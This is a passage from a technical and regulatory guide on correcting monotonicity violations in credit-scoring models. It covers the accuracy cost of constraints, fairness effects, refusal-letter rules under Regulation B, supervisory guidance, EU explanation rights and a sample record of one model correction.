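*Editable XAI* (2026) extends editing to rule-based explanations. In its first study, 14 participants inserted, deleted and changed conditions while an indicator showed the accuracy of their rule. Such an indicator helps people notice careless edits, but it can also discourage a sound one. On the pneumonia data, for example, it would show lower accuracy if someone removed the asthma rule.

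### Who should edit, and what to record

Editing a model can hide a fault without fixing it. In a set of intensive-care records, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* found a sharp drop in estimated risk at 332 on a measure of lung function. Someone had filled in missing measurements with the average, which was 332. Zhong and colleagues found a similar dip in 7,012 of 10,000 models of data from the same source, but some of the others had a jump upwards instead. They suggested that there were too few records in that range to estimate the risk reliably. Smoothing the curve without investigating would not show which explanation was right, and the model would still use the average for patients with missing measurements.

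Edits can also introduce a bias that barely changes overall accuracy. Suppose an editor adds 0.5 to the log odds of everyone with less than two years of credit history. This raises the estimated risk of an applicant at 10% to 15%, so a lender with a cutoff of 12% would now refuse them. The edit would mostly affect young people and recent immigrants. GAM Changer's comparison of affected people could reveal this, but only if someone checks it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot prevent overfitting, harmful bias or deliberate manipulation, and they call for guidelines and for research on how to audit edits.

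A lender can reduce these risks by having a specialist propose the edit, a developer check the data and the correlated features, and someone who gains nothing from the result approve or reject it. One participant in the loan study already worked with a legal compliance team that decided which features a model could include. The specialist should not decide alone, because participants in that study gave different reasons for the same edit and chose different edits for the same curve.

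Besides the reasons for the rule, the record should include the original model, the old and new values, and the evidence that the data or the model was at fault. It should also state how many decisions changed, for whom, and who approved the edit. GAM Changer automatically describes each change, but the user has to add the reason. One participant thought this history would be useful in documentation for auditors. Marking edited stretches on the curve itself also helps. Mitchell and colleagues removed the error bars from those stretches, so a reader can tell which parts came from the data and which from a person.

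When the lender retrains the model, the new curves will not contain the edits. Copying the old values into them could be a mistake, because the new data may have removed the fault or moved it to another feature. If the reason for each edit was recorded, the developer can check whether it still applies before making the edit again.

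## Checking the revised model: accuracy, remaining violations and who is affected

To measure how a correction affects accuracy, the developer trains the original and revised versions on the same records and compares them on the same test set. Each version needs its own tuning, because the tree depth or learning rate that suits an unconstrained model may not suit a constrained one. Koklev searched the same settings for both versions, trying 625 combinations on four datasets and 256 on the largest. He chose the best combination for each model by cross-validation within the training data, so the test records did not influence the choice.

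The comparison should cover both the order of the estimates and their size. The Brier score mixes the two, so it helps to check the size separately by sorting test borrowers into bands of predicted risk and comparing each band's average prediction with its default rate. If the estimates are too high or too low, the developer can correct them with an increasing function. The correction cannot bring back a monotonicity violation because it never reverses the order of two predictions.

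Small differences between the models' scores also need error bars. Koklev drew 1,000 random resamples of each test set, scored both models on every resample, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. Because both models are scored on the same resample, an easy set of borrowers raises both scores and has little effect on the difference.

Resampling the test set does not capture random variation from training. Among Lin and Wang's 100 models of the Taiwanese data, AUC varied by about 0.9% between random seeds, nearly as much as the average drop in AUC that Koklev measured after adding constraints on the same data. A developer should therefore train each version with several seeds and, if possible, on several splits. Koklev used one split per dataset and acknowledges this as a limitation.

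### The price of monotonicity

Koklev defines the price of monotonicity as the percentage by which a performance measure worsens when the developer adds the constraints. For AUC, the formula is

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%

For the Brier score, where lower is better, the two terms in the numerator change places. A negative value means the constraints improved the model.

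The table shows the average price across XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, with the lowest and highest of the three for AUC.

| Dataset | Training records | Test records | AUC price | Brier price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 225,277 | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.1) | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 45,000 | 0.2% (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9,000 | 1.1% (0.8 to 1.2) | 0.7% |
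| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 3,151 | 2.4% (2.0 to 2.9) | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 300 | 0.3% (−0.5 to 1.1) | 0.9% |

These figures are relative, so a 2.9% loss would lower an AUC of 0.900 to about 0.874. Because random guessing scores 0.5, the model's lead over guessing would shrink by 6.5%, from 0.400 to 0.374.

The 12.9% increase in the Brier score on the Polish data looks alarming partly because the scores themselves are small. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, so forecasting 4.7% for every company would score about 0.045. If the unconstrained model scored 0.030, to take an invented figure, a 12.9% increase would raise that to 0.034. That is still a substantial loss, because it would remove about a quarter of the model's advantage over the uniform forecast. Koklev also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged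 companies really go bankrupt and how many bankruptcies the model catches. The constraints reduced this area by 14% to 16%, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have underestimated the loss of performance.

In ten of the 15 combinations of dataset and library, the 95% range for the drop in AUC from adding the constraints excluded zero. Some of these drops may still be too small to matter, because with 225,277 test loans Koklev could distinguish a drop of 0.1% from zero. With 300 German applicants, the range for XGBoost's 1.1% drop ran from −1.0% to 3.2%. The German data therefore do not establish that constraints leave AUC intact, and CatBoost's apparent improvement may be due to chance.

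The large share of constrained features cannot fully explain the high performance loss on the Polish dataset, because the share was 64% on that dataset and 60% on Give Me Some Credit, where the loss was close to zero. Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of having many rules from the effect of having some wrong ones. The choice of library mattered less, with an average AUC loss of 0.6% for CatBoost and 0.9% for the other two.

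A low price does not prove that a correction worked, either, because the constraints may hardly have changed the model.

### Constraints in the wrong direction

Koklev's experiment with reversed rules, mentioned earlier, used XGBoost. Reversing every constraint raised the average loss in AUC from 0.9% to 8.6% and the average worsening in Brier score from 3.0% to 11.0%. Besides the large loss on Give Me Some Credit, the reversed rules reduced AUC by 9.7% on Lending Club and 5.6% on the Taiwanese data. The 2.5% reduction on German Credit could be due to chance.

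These figures depend on both the direction of the constrained features and how informative they are. When defaults in the data rise with late payments, a model with the reversed rule can usually do no better than ignore late payments, so the loss is roughly what the developer would see after deleting the feature. A small loss may therefore mean that the feature hardly matters rather than that its direction is doubtful.

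A large drop in accuracy shows that the intended rules conflict with the recorded outcomes, but those outcomes may be misleading. In the earlier lending example, a missed payment appeared to make approved borrowers safer. Enforcing the correct rule would therefore reduce accuracy on their records, while enforcing the reversed rule would not.

Koklev suggests reconsidering a set of constraints if imposing it reduces accuracy about as much as imposing the opposite constraints. Such a result is a sensible reason to investigate both the rules and the data.

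### Repeating the conflict tests

The developer should keep the pairs of applications that exposed the original violations and run the revised model on them first. The developer should then run a new search with the same settings, including the tests of pairwise rules and linked features.

For a feature with a built-in constraint, the violation rate should be exactly zero. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* reports such a test on records of 458,913 American Express customers. Raising one input at a time moved the score of an unconstrained model with 188 features in the wrong direction in 9.1% to 15.2% of cases, depending on the customer group and the features tested, but never did so for the constrained models. The expected directions came from the development data, not from specialists, so the test measured how often the unconstrained model departed from trends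 in its own data.

The same study shows that an earlier stage of the calculation can cause a violation even when the final model satisfies its constraint. The study's baseline first condensed each monthly series into a summary score, using the last, average, lowest and highest values along with their volatility. The summary score could rise or fall with volatility, while the final risk estimate could only rise with the summary score. Raising a borrower's balance in an unusually low month makes the series less volatile. If the summary score falls as a result, the risk estimate can fall too. Tan discloses this exception and reports results without the volatility feature. To catch such a fault, a developer has to change the raw monthly records and rerun every stage of the calculation.

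### Accuracy under stricter rules

Comparing constrained and unconstrained models makes sense for a lender that could use either. Tan argues in a companion paper that if the lender would never deploy a model that breaks the rules, both models compared should obey them. Constrained boosted trees with hand-made summaries of a payment history already obey the rules, so a new monotone model has to predict better than those trees do.

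On the American Express data, the benefit of learned features depended on how tightly the rules restricted the rest of the model. The recurrent model turned 15 monthly series into three features, which Tan added to several versions of a boosted-tree model. The performance measure, M, is the average of a ranking score and the share of defaults found among the 4% of customers ranked riskiest. The table shows results for a random test set.

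| Features in the original model | M lost compared with the unconstrained model | M gained from the learned features |
|---|---|---|
| All 188, unconstrained | none | no clear gain |
| 87, all constrained | about 0.014 | 0.003, but possibly zero |
| 15 summary scores, all constrained | about 0.090 | 0.004 |

The unconstrained model had an M of 0.783. Most of the drop in M in the last row came from reducing the data to 15 summaries, since constraining 87 features lowered M far less. The learned features recovered only about 5% of that drop. When Tan replaced the summaries with the 75 underlying statistics, the learned features did not improve the model. They helped again once Tan removed the 15 volatility statistics, which are informative but break the rule. A lender that allows volatility statistics would therefore gain little from the recurrent model.

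### Accuracy in a crisis

A random test set contains borrowers from the same period as the training data, so it does not show how a model performs when the economy changes. Tan trained models on Fannie Mae mortgages issued up to 2005 and tested them on those issued from 2007 to 2009. Fannie Mae is a company that buys American mortgages from lenders. Within the study's two-year window, 1.3% of the 2004 loans fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 9.8% of the 2007 loans.

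With three monthly series, adding the basic recurrent features raised AUC under some random seeds and lowered it under others, and the baseline's AUC varied by 0.014 between seeds. The extended version, which responds to economic conditions (here unemployment and house prices), raised AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 under all five seeds. Giving the boosted trees the two economic series as extra inputs lowered AUC by 0.002, because the trees had been trained only on values from a boom.

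Tan planned two of the five seeds in advance and added the other three after seeing results. A repeat on mortgages from Freddie Mac, a similar company, was planned entirely in advance and found a smaller gain of 0.006 to 0.013, which is probably the better estimate. Both tests cover the same crisis. For loans issued in 2020 and 2021, the gain was about 0.005 at Fannie Mae and not clearly above zero at Freddie Mac, although payment pauses make those default records hard to trust.

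Internal tests can also overestimate how well a model will perform in the near future. In Tan's own tests on data from a competition run by the lender Home Credit, the basic recurrent features improved the ranking of borrowers. But on the competition's hidden data from later weeks, they reduced the official score, which penalises declining performance, from 0.260 to 0.132 on one part of the data and from 0.209 to 0.044 on the other.

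### Which applicants get a different decision

Two models with similar AUCs can approve different people. To see the difference, the developer sets the same approval rate for both models and compares the default rates of applicants approved only by the first and those approved only by the second. Tan did this for 134,556 crisis-era mortgages at an 80% approval rate. The model with economic conditions changed the decision for 3% to 5% of the loans. Of the loans it newly approved, 3.3% to 4.4% defaulted, against 5.5% to 7.2% of those it newly refused. That amounts to 9 to 21 fewer defaults per 10,000 approvals. At a 90% approval rate, the benefit was no longer certain.

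Fannie Mae's records include the outcomes of all these loans. An ordinary lender has no outcomes for people it used to refuse, so it can measure the default rate among newly refused applicants but has to estimate the rate among newly approved ones.

*Constrained Machine Learning Models for Credit Default Prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) examines who gains and loses when XGBoost has to obey monotonicity constraints on Lending Club data. The constraints lowered high estimates of default risk and raised low ones. The estimates fell more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which explains why the constrained model was less accurate. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article by two of the same researchers, De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, adds that the low-risk borrowers whose estimates rose were often younger people with higher incomes.

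They found that performance fell in the second decimal place. The 0.1% loss Koklev reports on Lending Club data would lower an AUC of 0.700 by only 0.0007. The studies may differ because they used different features and rules, so a lender cannot assume that constraints will leave performance unchanged just because they did in another study using data from the same source.

Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit. The effect at a particular lender depends on its cutoff. Suppose the average risk is 20% and the constraints move every estimate a tenth of the way towards it. An applicant at 9% moves to 10.1%, so a lender with a cutoff of 10% now refuses them. If the cutoff is 25%, an applicant at 25.5% moves to just under 25% and now gets the loan. A lender that always approves the safest 80% would make the same decisions as before,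 because moving every estimate by the same proportion keeps applicants in the same order. Its decisions could change only if the constraints moved some estimates proportionally more than others.

A higher estimate for young, well-paid borrowers is not necessarily a mistake, since the old model may have relied on a quirk. The developer can compare both models' estimates with the group's actual default rate. If the old model predicted that 6% would default, the new one predicts 9%, and 6% did default, the constraint has made the estimate less accurate for that group.

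### Why a monotone model can still be unfair

A monotonicity constraint compares two versions of one application, whereas many definitions of fairness compare groups of people. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes two such measures for a bank. Demographic parity measures the difference between two groups' approval rates, which should be close to zero, and disparate impact measures their ratio, which should be close to one.

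A constraint can widen the gap between groups. In the four-cell example with a cutoff of 0.37, the constrained model refuses everyone with high utilisation, whereas the original approved those who also had a late payment. Suppose the lender has two equally large groups of applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation, no late payment | 20% | 20% |
| High utilisation, late payment | 10% | 30% |
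| Approved by the original model | 80% | 80% |
| Approved by the constrained model | 70% | 50% |

The constraint removes the violation but creates a gap of 20 percentage points, with a ratio of 0.71. Whether the gap is justified depends partly on why late payments are more common in group B and whether they predict default equally well in both groups. The monotonicity test cannot show either. A monotone model could even penalise people for living in a particular postcode, because a constraint on late payments does not restrict how it uses postcodes.

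Constraints can also narrow a gap between groups. In an experiment on funding proposals, *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* compared four groups defined by poverty level. It counted a gap only when it disadvantaged the group the rule was meant to favour. Constrained models had smaller gaps in overall approval rates and in approval rates among proposals with a positive outcome in the data. The second measure is called equal opportunity. In lending, it would compare approval rates among people who would repay. A lender has to calculate these rates before and after the correction, because the constraint alone does not determine whether they will rise or fall.

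### Explanations before and after

The revised model should also give applicants more sensible explanations. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, compares constrained and unconstrained models on this point. They work for Equifax, a credit bureau that sells NeuroDecision, the constrained neural network in the comparison.

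The main test used two networks with the same 56 features, trained on data from 200,000 people to predict serious arrears on subprime car loans. For each person, the researchers calculated how many points each feature took off the score compared with that feature's best possible value. The features that took off the most points became the reasons for a low score. The content or order of the reasons differed between the two networks 99.79% of the time.

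That figure is weak evidence that the unconstrained network's reasons were wrong. Many features may lower a borrower's score by nearly the same number of points, so slight differences between two good models can change the order of those features. A useful control would be to train the constrained network twice and count how often its reasons differ between the two runs.

The individual examples are more persuasive. In the unconstrained network, a larger amount past due raised one borrower's credit score. McBurnett and colleagues attribute this reversed effect to correlated features. Another borrower still owed 98% of their instalment loans, and that ratio was the main reason given for their low score, although owing more would have raised the score in this network. The constrained network had neither fault.

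They also tested XGBoost without constraints on 45,000 customers of a European lender. It gave some people better scores for having larger loan payments relative to their income. Its AUC was only about 0.0015 higher than NeuroDecision's, even though it used 80 features and NeuroDecision used 30. This supports constraining a model, but it gives no reason to prefer Equifax's product to XGBoost with constraints.

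McBurnett and colleagues also report that every unconstrained network they have compared with NeuroDecision fell behind it within a few months of deployment. Koklev's results suggest this does not hold for all kinds of model. Boosted trees trained on Lending Club loans up to 2015 had almost the same AUC with and without constraints when tested on loans from 2017 and 2018.

### Checks after each retraining

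Retraining can change the other results even when a built-in constraint guarantees that the model follows the rule. Each new version therefore needs the full comparison again, including the conflict tests, the list of changed decisions and the approval rates for each group.

Defaults take time to appear. McBurnett and colleagues need at least 25 months of data to build a model, and about three years in total to also test it on a later period. Approval rates are available immediately, and *Monitoring of Static Fairness* presents a way to track group fairness from a sequence of lending decisions. Small samples can cause false alarms. With 1,000 decisions per group and approval rates of 70% and 50%, chance alone can move the measured gap by about four percentage points in either direction.

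### When to relax a constraint

Koklev recommends constraining only the features with the clearest economic justification when accuracy is critical. For a constraint already in place, a lender can set a limit on the acceptable cost before seeing the results, and relax the constraint only if all of the following are true:

1. The cost exceeds the limit with several random seeds and on later loans.
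2. Removing the constraint recovers much of the loss. Correlated features may need to be released together, since each can hide the effect of the others. The developer should run these trials on validation data and save the test set for the final choice.
3. The checks for coding errors, selection and treatment effects find no fault in the data that would explain the pattern.
4. The rule is a forecast. If it is a commitment, such as never rewarding late payment, the lender keeps it and records the cost.

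A constraint can be relaxed over only part of a feature's range. In the hospital data, more visits predicted a higher risk of readmission only up to about 100 visits a year. A developer could replace the number of visits, v, with two features, min(v, 100) and max(v − 100, 0), and constrain only the first. The prediction then cannot fall as visits rise to 100, but above that it can rise or fall according to the data. Koklev lists constraints on part of a feature's range as a subject for future research, so their effect on the accuracy of credit models is still unknown.

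By these criteria, Koklev's results give little reason to relax the rules for Give Me Some Credit or Lending Club. The Polish rules are better candidates, because they are mostly forecasts and they clearly reduced accuracy with all three libraries. A lender with similar data could start by removing the constraints on the financial ratios whose direction of effect its specialists are least sure of.

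## What lenders must be able to show applicants and supervisors

A lender that changes its model or decides to leave it alone may later have to explain the result to a refused applicant, a bank supervisor or a court. The main American and European rules on credit decisions do not require monotonicity in general, although many people in the industry, including some of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer, treat it as part of the duty to explain.

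The nearest exception concerns age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the American law against discrimination in lending, lets a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, but old age must not count against them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, applicants aged 62 or over must score at least as well for age as the most favoured younger group. In an additive model, the risk curve for age from 62 onwards must therefore never rise above its lowest point before 62. The U-shaped curve that Koklev mentions would break this rule even if it fitted the data perfectly, so an American lender cannot leave the age curve unconstrained.

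### Reasons for a refusal

For other features, the law is about explaining the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of the section on refusals. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, these rules apply to its reasons:

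- They must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

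Telling applicants only that their score was too low does not meet the requirement.

If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons the lender gives must come from what the officer reviewed. In the earlier lending example, officers relied on references that the dataset did not record. The lender's old refusal letters should therefore mention those references, which could reveal the missing variable.

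A lender that scores an incomplete application and refuses it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason. If the model penalises applicants for leaving a field blank, the lender could therefore have no reason to give that is both accurate and permitted.

### Accurate reasons that make no sense

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

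In the four-cell example with a cutoff of 0.37, the lender refuses people who have high utilisation and no late payment, whose estimated risk is 0.40. The approved applicants closest to the cutoff have high utilisation and a late payment, with a risk of 0.36. Boosted trees have no separate score for each factor, so suppose the lender uses Shapley values instead:

| Comparison group | Share for late payments | Share for utilisation | Reason in the letter |
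|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants closest to the cutoff | +0.04 | 0 | Late payments |
| All applicants | −0.01 | +0.12 | Utilisation |

With the first comparison, the lender tells someone who has never paid late that the reason for denial is "late payments". The reason is accurate, because a late payment is the only difference between this applicant and the people just approved. But the applicant will probably suspect a mistake in their credit file and dispute a correct record.

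The second comparison makes the letter look sensible, even though the model is the same. A lender therefore cannot use a batch of reasonable-looking letters as evidence that its model follows the rules.

A monotonicity constraint on late payments makes the absurd letter impossible with either comparison. No one in the comparison group can have fewer late payments than an applicant with none, so replacing their number with zero can never raise the estimated risk. The applicant's share for late payments therefore cannot be positive.

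This is a good practical reason to constrain the model, but it doesn't create a legal duty to do so. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, so they may not replace the real reason with a more plausible one. The official interpretation expressly allows reasons that puzzle the applicant.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once gave more detailed advice about complex models. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, stated that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. It also warned that explanations computed after training only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check them. Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2023) noted that some data in these models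 may have no intuitive connection with repayment.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It gave general reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025): it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no need to preserve non-binding documents for those who had relied on them. In the notice, the bureau did not dispute what either circular had said about refusals, and it described the withdrawals as not necessarily final.

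The withdrawal of the circulars did not change the duty to give reasons. It left the statutes, the regulations and their official interpretations as they were, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explained (NCLC, 2025). A lender should now cite Regulation B instead of the circulars. It may face less pressure from the CFPB, but applicants can still sue under the Act.

### Unequal effects on groups

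Federal rules on group differences have changed more. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, such as people of one race, whether or not the lender intended it. The CFPB removed Regulation B's reference to an "effects test" for such cases in an amendment published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a neutral criterion now counts as discrimination only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

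This matters for corrections because a constraint can widen the gap between two groups' approval rates, as in the earlier example. If the groups differed by race, the wider gap alone would not violate the amended regulation, but it might still violate state law. New York and Illinois have their own fair-lending statutes, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the amendment appeared. Applicants can also argue in court that the Act itself covers disparate impact, and judges do not have to accept the bureau's reading.

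The amendment faces at least two lawsuits. In the first, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the bureau and its acting director (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) announced on 29 October 2026 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

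Because the law is so unsettled, a lender has good reason to keep measuring approval rates by group before and after each correction. It should also write down why it chose each rule, and do so before anyone calculates the group results. If someone later alleges that a rule was an intentional proxy, that record is better evidence than a reason supplied afterwards.

### Bank supervision

Supervisors look at how a bank manages the whole model. For 15 years, the main American text was the Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7, which recent papers on credit models still cite. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new letter will be most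 relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and announces a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of AI.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices.

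The guidance treats conceptual soundness as one part of validation. The bank assesses and documents the model's design, including the main modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements and selection of data, and how the developers built and tested it. For some models this may mean evaluating the underlying theory, while for others the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

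This passage does not mention monotonicity, and a bank could follow it using an unconstrained model that it had tested and could justify. A list of domain principles is still useful, because each principle is a qualitative judgement about how the model should behave. The pair tests show whether the finished model behaves that way.

Several other parts of the guidance apply directly to corrections:

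- If a design relies heavily on expert judgement, the bank can compare the model's outputs with real outcomes to assess that judgement. Koklev's reversed constraints are one way to do so.
- "Effective challenge" means critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed. A developer who draws a new curve and approves it alone does not provide this.
- Using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, as in the pneumonia and credit-limit examples.
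- A bank that buys a model should still understand its design and test its performance. The seller may keep the code secret, but the bank can run pair tests as long as it can submit applications and see the predictions.

The guidance covers boosted trees and ordinary neural networks but excludes generative AI. A bank that uses a language model to look for odd curves must therefore decide for itself what controls that step needs.

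### Explanations in the European Union

European applicants can ask for more than a list of factors. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

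In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court handling the dispute, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment. An expert appointed by the court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

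The Court of Justice instead ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

Such an account is a counterfactual explanation, and it can expose a violation that would not show in an American refusal letter. The refused applicant in the four-cell example could have been approved by lowering their utilisation or by missing a payment. A lender would naturally mention only the first, so the ruling does not guarantee that the fault is disclosed. But if the applicant asks what a late payment would have changed, an honest answer reveals it. The lender cannot instead describe how a more sensible model would have worked,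 because it must explain the principles it actually applied.

The firm that calculates the score may have the same duty as the lender. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in a 2023 ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

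The European Union's AI Act will add duties for the model as a whole. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Developers will then have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The documentation must include the main design choices and the reasons for them. A lender that develops its own model will therefore have to explain why it constrained a feature, although the Act does not require the constraint.

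### A record of one correction

A single record can supply much of this information if the people who correct the model write it as they work. The example below is for an invented lender that approves personal loans when the estimated risk of default is 12% or less. Its boosted-tree model had a monotonicity constraint on each of two counts of late debts, but it had no rule comparing the two.

| Entry | What the lender records |
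|---|---|
| Conflict | Rule: when a debt passes from 30–59 days late to 60 or more, the estimated risk must not fall. This is a commitment, because the lender does not want to reward people for paying later. One applicant had a debt in each stage and a risk of 14.1%. When the newer debt passed 60 days, the risk fell to 11.6%, and the model approved the loan. |
| Evidence | The developer repeated this change for all 1,840 applicants with a debt 30–59 days late, in a sample of 40,000 past applications. The risk fell by more than 0.5 percentage points for 276 of them (15%), and by 3.2 points at most. In 41 cases, a refusal became an approval. The fault appeared in 19 of 20 retrainings with different random seeds. |
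| Cause | The codes and default labels were correct. Only 38 borrowers in the training data had a debt in each stage, and the existing constraints did not compare the two counts. The lender had also refused most applicants with a debt over 60 days late, so selection may have contributed. |
| Remedy | The developer replaced the two counts with the number of debts at least 30 days late and the number at least 60 days late, and constrained the risk never to fall as either rises. The developer also constrained a correlated feature, the longest delay on any debt. The applicant's risk is now 13.2% before the change and 13.9% after it. A repeat of the full test found no violations. |
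| Cost | Average AUC over five seeds fell from 0.781 to 0.780, and the Brier score did not change. The new model would refuse 115 applicants whom the old one approved, and approve 97 whom it refused. Of the 115, 88 had received loans, and 15 of those defaulted (17%). The approval rate fell by 0.3 percentage points for applicants under 30 and rose by less than 0.1 for everyone else. |
| Approval | A credit officer proposed the rule, and a developer changed the model. The head of validation, who had worked on neither, approved it on 9 June 2026. The lender will repeat the tests after every retraining. |

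The lender should store both models and the two versions of the application with the record so that a supervisor can rerun the test. It should leave the entry on cause open. If the lender later lends to some randomly chosen people with seriously late debts, as Monedo did with its applicants, it can find out how much selection contributed.
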